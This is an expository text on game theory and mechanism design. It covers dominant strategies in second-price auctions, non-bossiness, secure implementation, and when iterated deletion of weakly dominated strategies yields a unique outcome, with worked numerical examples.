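The bidder's choice matters to the seller, since against a rival bid of 10, her bid of 11 brings in 10 dollars and her bid of 10 brings in nothing. Her choice can also matter to the rival. A rival with value 11 also has two weakly dominant bids, 11 and 12. If the rival bids 11, the rival gains 1 when she bids 10 and nothing when she bids 11. These two bidders can therefore bring the seller 0, 10 or 11 dollars, even though both play weakly dominant strategies.

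The problem disappears if bidders can name any amount and the auctioneer breaks ties at random, because bidding her value is then each bidder's only weakly dominant strategy.

### How far the choice rule fixes the payments

A choice rule assigns an outcome to each list of types. Suppose the rule decides who gets a unit of some good, and each player's payoff is her value for the unit if she gets it, minus what she pays. If her value can be any number in an interval, and truthful reporting is weakly dominant, then the choice rule nearly determines what everyone pays.

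To see why, hold the other players' reports fixed. All reports that win her the unit must cost her the same, because otherwise some type would switch to the cheapest of them. All reports that don't win it must cost the same too. Let p be the difference between these two payments. She wants the unit if her value is above p and doesn't want it if her value is below p. Truthful reporting is therefore weakly dominant only if the rule gives her the unit at values above p and withholds it at values below p. So p must be the threshold, meaning the lowest value at which the rule gives her the unit. Li writes the transfer to player i as

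tᵢ = −(threshold, if i gets a unit; otherwise 0) + rᵢ(the others' types),

and credits the result to arguments by Green and Laffont in 1977 and Holmström in 1979. The term rᵢ can be any function of the others' types.

In an auction that gives the object to the highest bidder, the threshold is the highest rival bid, so the formula gives Vickrey's price. The seller can still vary rᵢ, which depends only on the other bidders' bids. Suppose Ann values the object at 10 and Bob values it at 6, and the seller gives each of them a tenth of the other's bid. If both bid truthfully, Ann pays 6 and gets 0.60 back, while Bob loses and receives 1. Truthful bidding remains weakly dominant because neither can affect the amount the seller gives them. If losers must neither pay nor receive anything, rᵢ is 0 and only the second-price payments are possible.

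If a buyer's value can only be 5 or 10, and the rule gives her the unit only at 10, any price from 5 to 10 makes honest reporting weakly dominant. Adding possible values between 5 and 10 narrows this range, and if her possible values fill the whole interval, only one price remains.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, state the corresponding result for decisions that affect everyone, such as how much of a public good to provide. Suppose the rule always picks the decision with the largest surplus, meaning everyone's total benefit minus the cost. In a Groves–Clarke mechanism, each player receives the others' reported benefits minus the cost, plus a term that depends only on the others' reports. Her payoff is the whole surplus plus something she can't influence, so she wants the designer to maximise the true surplus, which an honest report achieves. Holmström showed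 that if benefits are differentiable in the players' types and the sets of types have no gaps, no other payments make this rule strategy-proof.

### Changing someone else's outcome at no cost

In a rule from one of Li's footnotes, agent 1 gets a unit if her value v₁ is above 0.5, and agent 2 gets one if his value v₂ is above v₁. Under the threshold formula with rᵢ = 0, agent 1 pays 0.5 for a unit and agent 2 pays v₁. Suppose v₁ = 0.8 and v₂ = 0.7. If both report truthfully, agent 1 gets a unit and gains 0.3, and agent 2 gets nothing. If agent 1 instead reports 0.6, she still pays 0.5 and gains 0.3, but agent 2 now gets a unit for 0.6 and gains 0.1.

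For agent 1, any report above 0.5 is weakly dominant, so weak dominance doesn't determine whether agent 2 gets a unit. Li's theory requires only weak implementation, which means the mechanism must have some weakly dominant strategies that together produce the outcome the choice rule prescribes. Full implementation in dominant strategies requires that outcome whichever weakly dominant strategies the players use. Truthful reports weakly implement the rule in the footnote but do not fully implement it.

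Non-bossiness is the property that no player can change the outcome without changing her own payoff. The idea goes back to Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein in 1981. Let t be a player's true type, t′ a false report and r a list of the others' reports. Saijo and colleagues call a choice rule f non-bossy if, whenever f(t, r) ≠ f(t′, r), type t gets different payoffs from these two outcomes.

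The second-price auction is bossy. Suppose Bob values the item at 6 and Ann bids 10. If Bob raises his bid from 6 to 8, Ann pays 2 more and his own payoff doesn't change. But against a rival bid of 7, Bob's bid of 8 would win and he would lose 1. The auction therefore satisfies weak non-bossiness, which requires only that a lie that changes the outcome against some reports also changes the liar's payoff against some reports, possibly different ones.

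Saijo and colleagues prove that a direct mechanism fully implements its choice rule in dominant strategies if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and weakly non-bossy. If a lie is weakly dominant alongside the truth, it always gives the liar the same payoff as the truth, so by weak non-bossiness it never changes the outcome. We can therefore replace each player's dominant report with the truth, one player at a time, without changing the outcome. Conversely, if a strategy-proof rule is not weakly non-bossy, some lie never changes the liar's payoff but sometimes changes the outcome. That lie is also weakly dominant, so the mechanism does not fully implement the rule.

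The footnote rule fails this test, since agent 1's switch from 0.8 to 0.6 never affects her own payoff. (A related condition, that a player's indifference carries over to the other players, matters when players delete dominated strategies repeatedly.)

A more complicated mechanism can sometimes remove the unwanted dominant strategies. Suppose agent 1's value is either 0.6 or 0.8, and we give agent 2 the extra option to challenge. If he does, he pays a fine of 1 and gets nothing, while agent 1 gets a unit for 0.7 if she reported 0.8 and nothing if she reported 0.6. Agent 2 never wants to challenge, because reporting honestly always gives him at least 0. But a weakly dominant strategy for agent 1 must be optimal even if he does challenge, and in that case she misses a gain of 0.1 if her value is 0.8 and she reports 0.6. Truth-telling therefore becomes her only weakly dominant strategy.

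But if agent 1 expects no challenge, reporting 0.6 doesn't lower her payoff, so the wrong outcome is still a Nash equilibrium outcome. Saijo and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Rafael Repullo that whenever an indirect mechanism fully implements a rule in dominant strategies and the direct mechanism does not, the indirect mechanism has a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

### Other equilibria of the second-price auction

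Even if every player has exactly one weakly dominant strategy, the game can have other equilibria, such as the one in which Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 20. Suppose Ann and Bob know each other's values, 10 and 6. Ties aside, these are all the equilibria in which neither of them randomises:

| Winner | Ann's bid | Bob's bid | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | At least 6, and above Bob's | At most 10 | Bob's bid |
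| Bob | At most 6 | At least 10 | Ann's bid |

When Ann wins, Bob's bid must be at most 10, since otherwise she would rather lose, and hers must be at least 6, since otherwise Bob would outbid her. Similar reasoning gives the second row. Saijo and colleagues call the first row the good Nash area and the second the bad one, because the object goes to the bidder who values it more only in the first. The price in the good area can still be anything from 0 to 10, compared with 6 when both bid their values.

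Equilibria like the one in which Bob wins and pays nothing also exist with private values and any number of bidders. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) points out that if all values lie between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for one bidder to always bid 1 and the others to always bid 0.

Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, characterise all the Nash equilibria for three or more bidders with independent private values. Each equilibrium has a threshold. Bidders with values above the threshold bid their values. When values are below it, one favoured bidder bids the threshold and the others bid 0. The threshold is 0 under truthful bidding and the highest possible value in the equilibrium with bids of 1 and 0.

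Suppose the threshold is 4 and Ann is the favoured bidder. Ann values the object at 1, Bob at 3 and Carl at 2. Ann bids 4 and the others bid 0, so she wins and pays nothing, although Bob values the object most. Bob could win only by paying at least 4, which is more than the object is worth to him. Ann risks nothing by bidding 4, because her rivals bid either 0 or more than 4.

Blume and Heidhues also prove that any effective reserve price makes the equilibrium unique. A reserve price is a minimum below which the seller won't sell, and it is effective if bidders sometimes have values below it. Suppose the reserve is 1 and Ann's value is 0.5. A bid of 4 would now sometimes win her the object for 1, at a loss of 0.5, so she stays out. Bob, with a value of 3, then has some chance of winning the object for 1, so a bid of 0 is no longer a best reply for him. In the only remaining equilibrium, everyone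 whose value exceeds the reserve bids their own value.

This argument works because Bob can't be sure that Ann's value is above the reserve. If Ann and Bob both know that her value is 10 and his is 6, Ann bidding 0 and Bob bidding 20 is still an equilibrium with a reserve of 1, and Bob pays 1.

The number of bidders also matters. With two bidders, Ann and Bob could bid truthfully except when their values are between 4 and 6. In that range, Ann bids 6 and Bob bids 4. Neither could gain by changing, since each faces only rival bids of at most 4 or at least 6. If Carl joins and bids as Bob does, then Bob and Carl sometimes tie at 4 when Ann's value is below 4. Either would do better by bidding slightly more, so these strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

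### Secure implementation

Saijo and colleagues call a choice rule securely implementable if a single mechanism has weakly dominant strategies that produce the prescribed outcome and all its Nash equilibria produce that outcome too. They show that a rule is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has what they call the rectangular property.

The rectangular property compares a list of reports with the list of true types. If each player, holding the others' reports fixed, gets the same payoff from her report as from the truth, then the reports must lead to the same outcome as the true types. In a strategy-proof direct mechanism the truth is always a best reply, so a list of reports is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each report does as well as the truth. The property therefore rules out Nash equilibria with the wrong outcome. Indirect mechanisms don't help here, because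 whenever some mechanism securely implements a rule, the direct one does too.

The rectangular property implies non-bossiness, and it also rules out cases where no person's lie hurts her given the others' reports, but the lies together change the outcome. Suppose three people vote on a number, the median vote wins, and each person's payoff falls as the result moves away from her ideal. If all three have an ideal of 7 but vote 2, nobody can move the median alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with the wrong result. The rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, but it isn't securely implementable. Saijo and colleagues prove that with preferences of this kind and no payments, a securely implementable rule that always picks a single outcome must have a dictator, who gets her favourite among the outcomes the rule can produce.

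Payments don't guarantee a single outcome in yes-or-no decisions either. Suppose two neighbours are deciding whether to build a road worth 5 to the first and 3 to the second, after costs, but they report −4 and −6. If only the first told the truth, the reported total would be 5 − 6 = −1, and if only the second did, it would be 3 − 4 = −1, so neither honest report would change the decision. Under any payments that make honesty weakly dominant, a report that leaves the decision unchanged also leaves the player's own payment unchanged. Both lies are therefore best replies, and the neighbours don't build a road worth 8 to them together. Saijo and colleagues use this construction to prove that no surplus-maximising rule for a yes-or-no decision is securely implementable when the benefits can be any number.

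Secure implementation is easier when the decision can vary continuously. Suppose two people choose the level of a public good, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and her ideal. The designer picks the average of the two reported ideals and charges each person the square of the distance between that average and the other's report, which is a Groves–Clarke payment. If the ideals are 2 and 6, honest reports lead to a level of 4, and the first person loses 4 from the level and 4 from the payment, for a total of 8. If she reports 4 instead, the level is 5 and she loses 9 from the level and 1 from the payment, for a total of 10. Misreporting her ideal by d raises her total loss by d²/2, whatever the other person reports. Truth-telling is therefore strictly dominant, so there is only one equilibrium.

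A rule can be securely implementable without strictly dominant strategies. In one example from Saijo and colleagues, players divide a cake and make payments. A player who values cake too little to get any may still get none if she lies slightly about her value, so the lie doesn't hurt her. With suitable payments, it doesn't affect anyone else either, so every equilibrium leads to the prescribed division.

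Saijo and colleagues show that if the same two conditions hold when types are private, every Bayesian-Nash equilibrium produces the outcome the rule prescribes at every list of types that the players don't rule out. This is true whatever priors the players hold, so the designer doesn't have to know them.

### An experiment on secure mechanisms

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and colleagues, 2006) compared two strategy-proof mechanisms in the laboratory. The first was the pivotal mechanism for a yes-or-no project, in which a person pays only if her report changes the decision, and then pays the amount the others lose from the change. This mechanism has many Nash equilibria, some with the wrong decision. The second was a Groves–Clarke mechanism for players who each have an ideal level of a public good, and it has a single Nash equilibrium. Subjects played in pairs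 and saw only tables of the payoffs from each combination of choices. The experimenters did not explain the rules because they wanted to keep their complexity from confusing people.

Subjects chose their dominant strategies significantly less often in the pivotal mechanism. This supports the idea that bad equilibria do harm in practice, but the two mechanisms also differ in how lying affects payoffs. In a Groves–Clarke mechanism like the one for ideals of 2 and 6, every lie reduces the liar's payoff. In the pivotal mechanism, many lies leave the liar's payoff unchanged against most of the reports the other person might make. According to *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, this kind of payoff pattern makes it difficult for subjects to see why truth-telling is the only dominant strategy. Some subjects may therefore have misreported without settling into an equilibrium. The comparison can't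 separate the effect of the number of equilibria from the effect of the strength of the incentive to be honest.

### Which bad equilibria to expect

Secure implementation excludes every equilibrium with the wrong outcome, however implausible. In *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, Velez and Brown (2019, revised November 2026) exclude only the plausible ones. Based on a regularity in experimental data, they assume that people choose an action more often the higher its expected payoff, and choose actions with equal expected payoffs equally often. An equilibrium is plausible if such behaviour can come arbitrarily close to it.

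A weakly dominant report always has the highest expected payoff, so with k possible reports, people choose it at least 1/k of the time, including in any plausible equilibrium. Ann and Bob know each other's values, which are 10 and 6, and Ann must therefore bid 10 at least sometimes. If Bob bids 20 against that bid, he wins at a price of 10 and loses 4. Against Ann's other bids, 20 never does better than 6. Bidding 20 is therefore no longer a best reply for Bob, and the whole area of bad equilibria disappears.

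Bob can still affect the price. If Ann always bids 10 or more, he can bid 9 without risk, and she then pays 9 instead of 6. If he thinks Ann's value might be 8, a bid of 9 could win at a price of 8 and lose him 2, so he avoids it. The more values he considers possible for Ann, the fewer untruthful bids he can make without risk.

A failure can also require two bidders to change their bids. Suppose Ann's value is 10, Bob and Carl both have a value of 6, and everyone knows this. If Bob and Carl both bid 3, Ann pays 3. If only one of them bids 3, she still pays 6. Neither loses anything by bidding 3, since Ann wins anyway.

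Velez and Brown prove that a direct mechanism gives the prescribed outcome in every plausible equilibrium, for every common prior, if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. If every player considers every combination of the others' types possible, weak non-bossiness can replace non-bossiness. Weak non-bossiness is also the condition for full implementation in dominant strategies. Median voting is strategy-proof and non-bossy, even though it isn't securely implementable. When all three voters have an ideal of 7, each votes 7 at least some of the time in a plausible equilibrium, so a voter may face one vote for 2 and one for 7. Her own vote would then decide the result, so voting 2 is a mistake.

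These results fit a belief among experimental economists that strategy-proof mechanisms work better when people don't know one another's preferences. Velez and Brown cite a 2007 experiment on second-price auctions by James Andreoni and colleagues as an example. Their guarantee applies only to behaviour close to equilibrium, and inexperienced subjects may be far from it.

### Making every lie costly

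If every type of every player has a strictly dominant strategy, each player has only one weakly dominant strategy, and the game has only one Nash equilibrium. The second-price auction isn't strictly strategy-proof in this sense, because a bid of 12 does as well as a bid of 10 against most rival bids.

Adding a small random element changes that. Suppose that with probability 0.1 the seller ignores the auction, picks Ann or Bob at random, and draws a price uniformly between 0 and 20. The chosen bidder buys at that price if it is below her bid. If Ann's value is 10 and she bids 12, her lie changes the result of this lottery only when the price falls between 10 and 12, and she then loses 1 on average. The seller picks her and draws such a price with probability 0.05 × 0.1, so the lie costs her 0.005 in expectation. A bid of b costs her (b − 10)²/800, and she never gains in the auction itself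 by bidding untruthfully. Truthful bidding is therefore strictly dominant once we average over chance moves. Bob's bid of 20 costs him 0.245, so the equilibrium in which he wins and pays nothing no longer exists.

*Strictly strategy-proof auctions* (Escudé and Sinander, 2020) shows that an arbitrarily small change can make any strategy-proof auction strictly strategy-proof when private values are described by a single number. Strictness requires that a bidder's chance of winning always rises with her value, and a random price ensures this.

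The lottery makes the incentive strict, but the seller loses whenever it leaves the object unsold or gives it to the bidder who values it less. The incentive is also tiny. Losing half a cent is unlikely to teach Ann not to bid 12 if she can't already see why she shouldn't. Even if the seller always used the lottery instead of the auction, that bid would cost her only 5 cents on average.

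## When does repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies lead to a single outcome?

In most games at least one player has no weakly dominant strategy, but deleting weakly dominated strategies may still settle what happens. In the entry game, for example, the entrant should enter once we delete the incumbent's weakly dominated plan to fight. In general, we delete one or more weakly dominated strategies, then do the same in the smaller game that is left, until no strategy weakly dominates another. Deletion solves a game if each player's payoff is then the same whichever surviving strategies the players use.

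Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, gives an example that Hervé Moulin described in 1986. Three or more players each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize, split in case of a tie. Nobody has a weakly dominant number. But two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so 67 weakly dominates every higher number. Once those are deleted, two thirds of the average can't exceed 44.7, so 45 weakly dominates every higher remaining number. Further rounds of deletion leave only 1 for each player.

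In a finite game, the order in which we delete strictly dominated strategies does not affect which strategies remain. If a strictly dominates b, a does better in every contingency, including those that remain after other deletions. If we delete a first, the strategy that strictly dominates a also strictly dominates b. So b is eventually deleted in any order. The order can matter with weak dominance because a may do better than b in only one contingency, and an earlier deletion can remove that contingency.

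### Deleting the same strategies in a different order

In this game Rowena chooses a row and Colin chooses a column. Rowena's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B, and neither of Colin's columns weakly dominates the other. If we delete T, Colin gets 1 or 0 from L and 1 in both cases from R, so R weakly dominates L. If we delete B instead, L weakly dominates R. What is left at the end depends on the order:

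| Deletions | What is left | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| T, then L | M and B against R | (2, 1) |
| B, then R | T and M against L | (1, 1) |
| T and B together | M against L and R | (1, 1) or (2, 1) |

Colin would choose L to guard against Rowena playing T, and R to guard against her playing B. Deleting only T assumes that Colin rules out T but still sees a small chance of B. Rowena has an equally good reason to avoid both, so nothing in the game favours one order of deletion over the other.

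The order of deletion can affect the outcome even when every player has exactly one weakly dominant strategy. Suppose Ann and Bob value an object at 10 and 6, know each other's values, and make whole-dollar bids in a second-price auction that breaks ties at random. For each bidder, bidding their own value weakly dominates all their other bids. If we delete all the other bids at once, Ann wins and pays 6. If we first delete only Ann's other bids, Bob knows that she will bid 10. We can then delete his bids of 10 or more, which would lose him money on average, but his bids from 0 to 9 all give him 0, so none weakly dominates another. Ann still wins, but she may pay anything from 0 to 9.

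Deletion can also remove Nash equilibria. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Apt adds a third option, Edge, and both players lose 1 if either chooses it. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one where both choose Edge. Heads weakly dominates Edge for each player, and deleting Edge leaves no such equilibrium.

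In a finite game, any equilibrium of the smaller game left after deleting weakly dominated strategies is also an equilibrium of the original game. If a deleted strategy were a better reply to the other players than the player's equilibrium strategy, some surviving strategy would do at least as well, and the player would already want to switch to it in the smaller game.

### Indifference that everyone shares

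Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, found a condition under which the order of deletion makes no difference. The condition, called transference of decision-maker indifference, is that whenever player i is indifferent between two of her strategies a and b in some contingency c, all the other players are indifferent too. In symbols, if uᵢ(a, c) = uᵢ(b, c), then uⱼ(a, c) = uⱼ(b, c) for every player j. Non-bossiness is a similar condition on a choice rule.

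Rowena and Colin's game violates the condition. If Rowena plays M, Colin gets 1 from either column, but Rowena gets 1 if he chooses L and 2 if he chooses R. The auction also violates it, since Bob gets the same payoff from every losing bid, but Ann's payoff depends on which one he makes.

Suppose we change the two cells with payoffs (2, 1) to (2, 2). Colin is now never indifferent between L and R, and whenever two rows give Rowena the same payoff, they give Colin the same payoff too. If we delete T first, R strictly dominates L. If we delete B first, L is better for Colin against T and R is better against M, so he can't delete either column until T is deleted too. Every order now ends at (2, 2).

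To see why the condition works, suppose a weakly dominates b but we delete some other strategies first. Then a is still never worse than b in the remaining contingencies. (If we have deleted a, some survivor does at least as well as a.) If a is still better than b in at least one of these contingencies, we can still delete b. Otherwise the player is indifferent between a and b in all of them, and by the condition everyone else is too. Then b duplicates a, and keeping it doesn't change anyone's payoffs.

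So if we can make either of two deletions, we can make one and then the other, apart from copies, and the two sequences meet again. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* (Apt, 2018) completes the argument with Max Newman's 1942 lemma. By this lemma, if a process must eventually stop and sequences that split at any step can always meet again, the process has only one possible end point.

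The proof is by contradiction. Suppose game X has two different end points, one reached through a first step to Y and the other through a first step to Z. Y and Z can both lead to some game W, which has an end point. That end point differs from at least one of X's two, so Y or Z also has two different end points. Repeating the argument gives an endless sequence of smaller and smaller games, which is impossible. Apt uses a version of the lemma that ignores copies and the names of strategies.

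After we delete T in the original game between Rowena and Colin, we can delete either L or B, and the two choices never lead to the same reduced game. If we delete B, Rowena has only M left, and Colin is indifferent between L and R. R therefore no longer weakly dominates L, but L isn't a copy of R either, because Rowena's payoff depends on which one Colin plays.

Marx and Swinkels also define a more cautious kind of deletion that works in every finite game. A player's strategy a nicely weakly dominates b if a weakly dominates b and, whenever the other players' choices leave that player indifferent between a and b, everyone else is indifferent too. In the original game, M nicely weakly dominates T and B, but R never nicely weakly dominates L, so deleting only nicely dominated strategies ends with M against both columns, whatever the order. The remaining payoffs, (1, 1) and (2, 1), include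 the results of all three sequences in the table above. Marx and Swinkels prove that, in general, nice deletion sets an upper bound on what ordinary deletion can leave in any order.

Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, compares deleting some of the weakly dominated strategies in each round with deleting all of them. When indifference is shared among the players, the game left after k rounds of partial deletion can be reduced, in at most k more rounds, to one equivalent to the game left after k rounds of full deletion.

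The order of deletion can also make no difference in supermodular games, where each player gains more from raising her own choice when the others choose higher. *Iterative Weak Dominance and Interval-Dominance Supermodular Games* (Sobel, 2017) derives bounds on the surviving strategies in a somewhat wider class of games and gives conditions under which the bounds don't depend on the order.

### Backward induction as deletion

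A game has perfect information if every player sees all the earlier moves, so that every information set contains a single history. We can solve such a game by backward induction, which finds the best choices at the last moves and then works back to the start.

At the last move of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's tree, player 1 prefers G, which gives her 2, to H, which gives her 1. Player 2 therefore expects 10 from F and 5 from E, so he would choose F after B. He would choose C after A. Player 1 then gets 3 from A and 2 from B, so she opens with A, and the payoffs are (3, 8).

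Deletion in the table follows the same path. BG weakly dominates BH. Once BH is deleted, CF weakly dominates player 2's other three strategies. AG and AH give player 1 a payoff of 3 against CF, while BG gives her 2, so BG is deleted and the only remaining outcome is A followed by C.

Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, prove that repeated deletion leads to a single outcome in every finite game of perfect information without relevant ties. A game has no relevant ties if, for any two endings, the player who moves where their paths split gets different payoffs from them. At each point where backward induction picks a move, we delete the moving player's strategies that can reach that point but choose a different move there. Each deleted strategy is weakly dominated by a version of it that makes the move backward induction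 picks. The two do equally well if play doesn't reach that point, and the corrected version does strictly better if it does, because earlier deletions have left only one result after each move.

In a game without relevant ties, every order of deletion leads to the same ending. If a player changes her strategy and her payoff stays the same, the ending hasn't changed, so nobody else's payoff changes either. Marx and Swinkels's condition therefore holds, and every order leaves the payoffs that backward induction finds. Any two endings give at least one player different payoffs, so only one ending has those payoffs.

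The surviving strategies can differ from the backward-induction strategies, though. In a game by Philip Reny, player 1 can stop at once, with payoffs (2, 0). If she continues, player 2 can stop at (0, 1). If he continues, player 1 can stop at (1, 0). If she continues again, player 2 chooses between (0, 2) and (3, 0). Under backward induction, each player stops at every opportunity, and player 2 chooses (0, 2) at the end.

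Now suppose we delete all the weakly dominated strategies in each round. In the first round we delete player 1's plan to continue and then stop, which gives her at most 1, and player 2's plan to continue and then choose (3, 0). Player 1's remaining plans are to stop at once or to continue twice. If she continues twice, player 2 gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. His surviving strategy is therefore to continue, whereas under backward induction he stops. Player 1 stops at once in either case, so the payoffs are (2, 0).

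The two orders correspond to different beliefs player 2 could have if player 1 unexpectedly continued. In backward induction, he expects her to choose sensibly from then on, whatever she did before. In the faster order, he reasons that she must be hoping for 3, since she turned down 2.

### Ties and voting

Ties in payoffs can stop repeated deletion from leading to a single outcome. Suppose player 1 can end the game with payoffs (1, 1) or let player 2 choose between (2, 0) and (0, 0). Player 2 is indifferent, so we can't delete either of his strategies. Player 1's best move depends on what he would choose, so we can't delete either of hers.

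But a player's indifference between two results causes no problem if every other player is indifferent between them too. This is why deletion works in voting games, which Moulin studied in 1979. Many combinations of votes elect the same candidate, but a voter who ranks the candidates strictly is indifferent between two results only if the same candidate wins in both, and then everyone else is indifferent too. Moulin's proof that deletion leads to a single outcome in these games had a gap, which Jean-Charles Rochet closed in 1980 and Rodney Gretlein in 1983.

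Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl vote between x and y, and then between the winner and z. Ann ranks the options x, y, z; Bob ranks them y, z, x; and Carl ranks them z, x, y. If everyone votes honestly, x beats y and then loses to z, which is Ann's last choice. Repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies starts with the last vote. Voting honestly is weakly dominant there, so z would beat x, and y would beat z. The first vote is therefore a choice between z and y. Ann and Bob prefer y, so Ann votes for y instead of her favourite, x, and y wins.

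*Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* extends the result on backward induction to trees that may have infinitely many branches, as long as every play eventually ends. It allows ties, but the game must have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the tree onwards. If there are several such equilibria, they must all give the players the same payoffs from each point onwards.

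Repeated deletion can leave more than one outcome even when the whole game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 gets whatever share she demands below 100, but if she demands all 100, player 2, who is indifferent, decides whether she gets 100 or nothing. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, she demands 100 and he lets her have it. If he were going to refuse, she would have no best demand, because she could always gain by demanding slightly closer to 100. Deletion rules out every demand below 100 but never rules out his refusal, so she may end up with either 100 or nothing.

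### Chess in two rounds

Chess has perfect information and many ties, since many possible games end in a draw. But each player's gain is the other's loss, so when one player is indifferent, so is the other. Christian Ewerhart proved in 2002 that two rounds of deleting every weakly dominated strategy are enough to solve any finite game of this kind with three possible results. Backward induction, by contrast, has to work through the whole depth of the tree.

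In a finite game like chess, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. If White can force a win, her winning strategies weakly dominate all her others, and one round of deletion leaves only wins for White. The same is true for Black.

Suppose instead that both can force a draw. In the first round, we delete every White strategy that can reach a position from which White can force a win but might then fail to win. A strategy that plays the same way elsewhere and always wins from that position weakly dominates it. If a Black strategy can still lose, then at some point in the losing game Black could have held the draw but moved to a position where White can force a win. All of White's remaining strategies win from there, so Black loses whenever play reaches that point. A Black strategy that holds the draw from that point and plays the same way elsewhere is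 never worse and is sometimes better, so we delete the losing strategy in the second round. The same argument with the colours reversed rules out wins for Black, so only draws are left.

More generally, Ewerhart showed that m − 1 rounds are enough to reach a single outcome in finite two-player games of perfect information with opposed interests and m possible results. Østerdal gives a shorter proof that deletes whole branches of the tree. Chess remains hard to solve this way because even the first round would require comparing an astronomical number of strategies.

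### Dominance at an information set

In game trees where players can't see every earlier move, we can look for strategies that do badly at a particular information set. In *Conditional dominance, rationalizability, and game forms*, Shimoji and Watson (1998) say that a strategy a, which may be randomised, conditionally dominates b if both strategies reach some information set and a does strictly better than b in every remaining contingency that reaches it. At least one such contingency must remain.

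In the entry game, accommodating conditionally dominates fighting because it is strictly better once the entrant has entered. If all players choose at the same time, each has only one information set, which every contingency reaches, so conditional dominance is the same as strict dominance. Deletion by conditional dominance therefore removes nothing in Rowena and Colin's game, which avoids the problem of order but leaves all the payoffs possible.

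At the start of the procedure, any strategy that is conditionally dominated at an information set is also weakly dominated in the normal form. The strategy that dominates it is identical except that it switches to the better plan from that information set onwards. A weakly dominated strategy need not be conditionally dominated, because it may tie with the strategy that dominates it in some of the contingencies that reach the information set.

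Shimoji and Watson prove that repeated conditional deletion leaves exactly the strategies that are rationalizable in the sense David Pearce proposed in 1984 for games in tree form. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, explains what this kind of rationalizability assumes about the players. Each player has a belief about the others at each of her information sets and changes it only if play contradicts it. At each set, she believes the others are as strategically rational as what she has seen allows, and she chooses a best reply to her belief.

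A game by Andrés Perea shows how such beliefs work. Rowena can choose Out, which ends the game with payoffs (3, 0), or In. After In, she and Colin choose at the same time:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

If we delete as much as possible in each round, we first delete Rowena's plan "In, then Top", because it gives her at most 2 and Out gives her 3. In the same round we delete Colin's Right, because Left always gives him more. The only plan left that reaches Colin's information set is "In, then Bottom". Colin reasons that if Rowena has given up 3, she must be hoping for 4, which she can get only from Bottom. Middle is better for him than Left against Bottom, so in the second round we delete Left. We also delete "In, then Bottom", which now gives Rowena only 1. This leaves Out and Middle.

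We could also delete more slowly. After we delete Right, Top is better than Bottom for Rowena, so we delete "In, then Bottom". Left is then better than Middle for Colin, so we delete Middle. Finally, we delete "In, then Top", which leaves Out and Left. Colin's surviving strategy is different this time, but Rowena chooses Out in both cases.

Battigalli proves that in finite games of perfect information without relevant ties, backward induction, Pearce's rationalizable strategies, and repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies all lead to the same outcome.

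### Why every order leaves the same endings

Chen and Micali (2013) prove in *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games* that the order of conditional deletion never affects which terminal histories (complete sequences of moves) can occur. They use a new notion, distinguishable dominance. A contingency distinguishes two strategies if they lead to different terminal histories in it. Strategy a distinguishably dominates b if at least one remaining contingency distinguishes them and a does strictly better than b in every such contingency.

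In one of their examples, player 1 chooses a or b. Player 2 sees her move and chooses c or d after a, and e or f after b:

| | ce | cf | de | df |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| b | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |

The strategies ce and de lead to different endings only if player 1 chooses a, and then de gives player 2 a higher payoff. So de distinguishably dominates ce. The strategy df weakly dominates ce but doesn't distinguishably dominate it, because if player 1 chooses b, ce leads to e and df leads to f, and these different endings give player 2 the same payoff.

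If we delete every dominated strategy at once, we remove a, because b always gives player 1 more, and ce and cf, because de and df dominate them. This leaves b against de and df. If we instead delete only a at first, ce and de always lead to the same ending, and so do cf and df. Since e and f also give player 2 the same payoff, all four of player 2's strategies survive. Either way, the possible terminal histories are b followed by e and b followed by f.

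Chen and Micali prove that, for any two orders of deletion, we can match each player's surviving strategies under one order with those under the other, treating indistinguishable strategies as the same. If the players switch to the matching strategies, the terminal history doesn't change. The theorem doesn't guarantee a single outcome, and two survive here.

The proof resembles the argument for shared indifference. Suppose a distinguishably dominates b and we delete some of the other players' strategies first. If a remaining contingency distinguishes a and b, then a is better there and we can still delete b. Otherwise, a and b lead to the same ending in all the remaining contingencies, so keeping b makes no difference. We don't have to consider payoff ties between different endings, because distinguishable dominance doesn't allow them.

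Repeated deletion under conditional dominance doesn't always lead to a single outcome. In a game with the same moves, let player 2's payoff be 2 from c, 1 from d, 0 from e and 3 from f. Player 1's payoffs from the same endings are 1, 2, 3 and 0. Suppose that ce and df are player 2's only remaining strategies. Each conditionally dominates the other, since ce is better after a and df is better after b. If we delete ce, player 1 chooses a and the payoffs are (2, 1). If we delete df, she chooses b and the payoffs are (3, 0).

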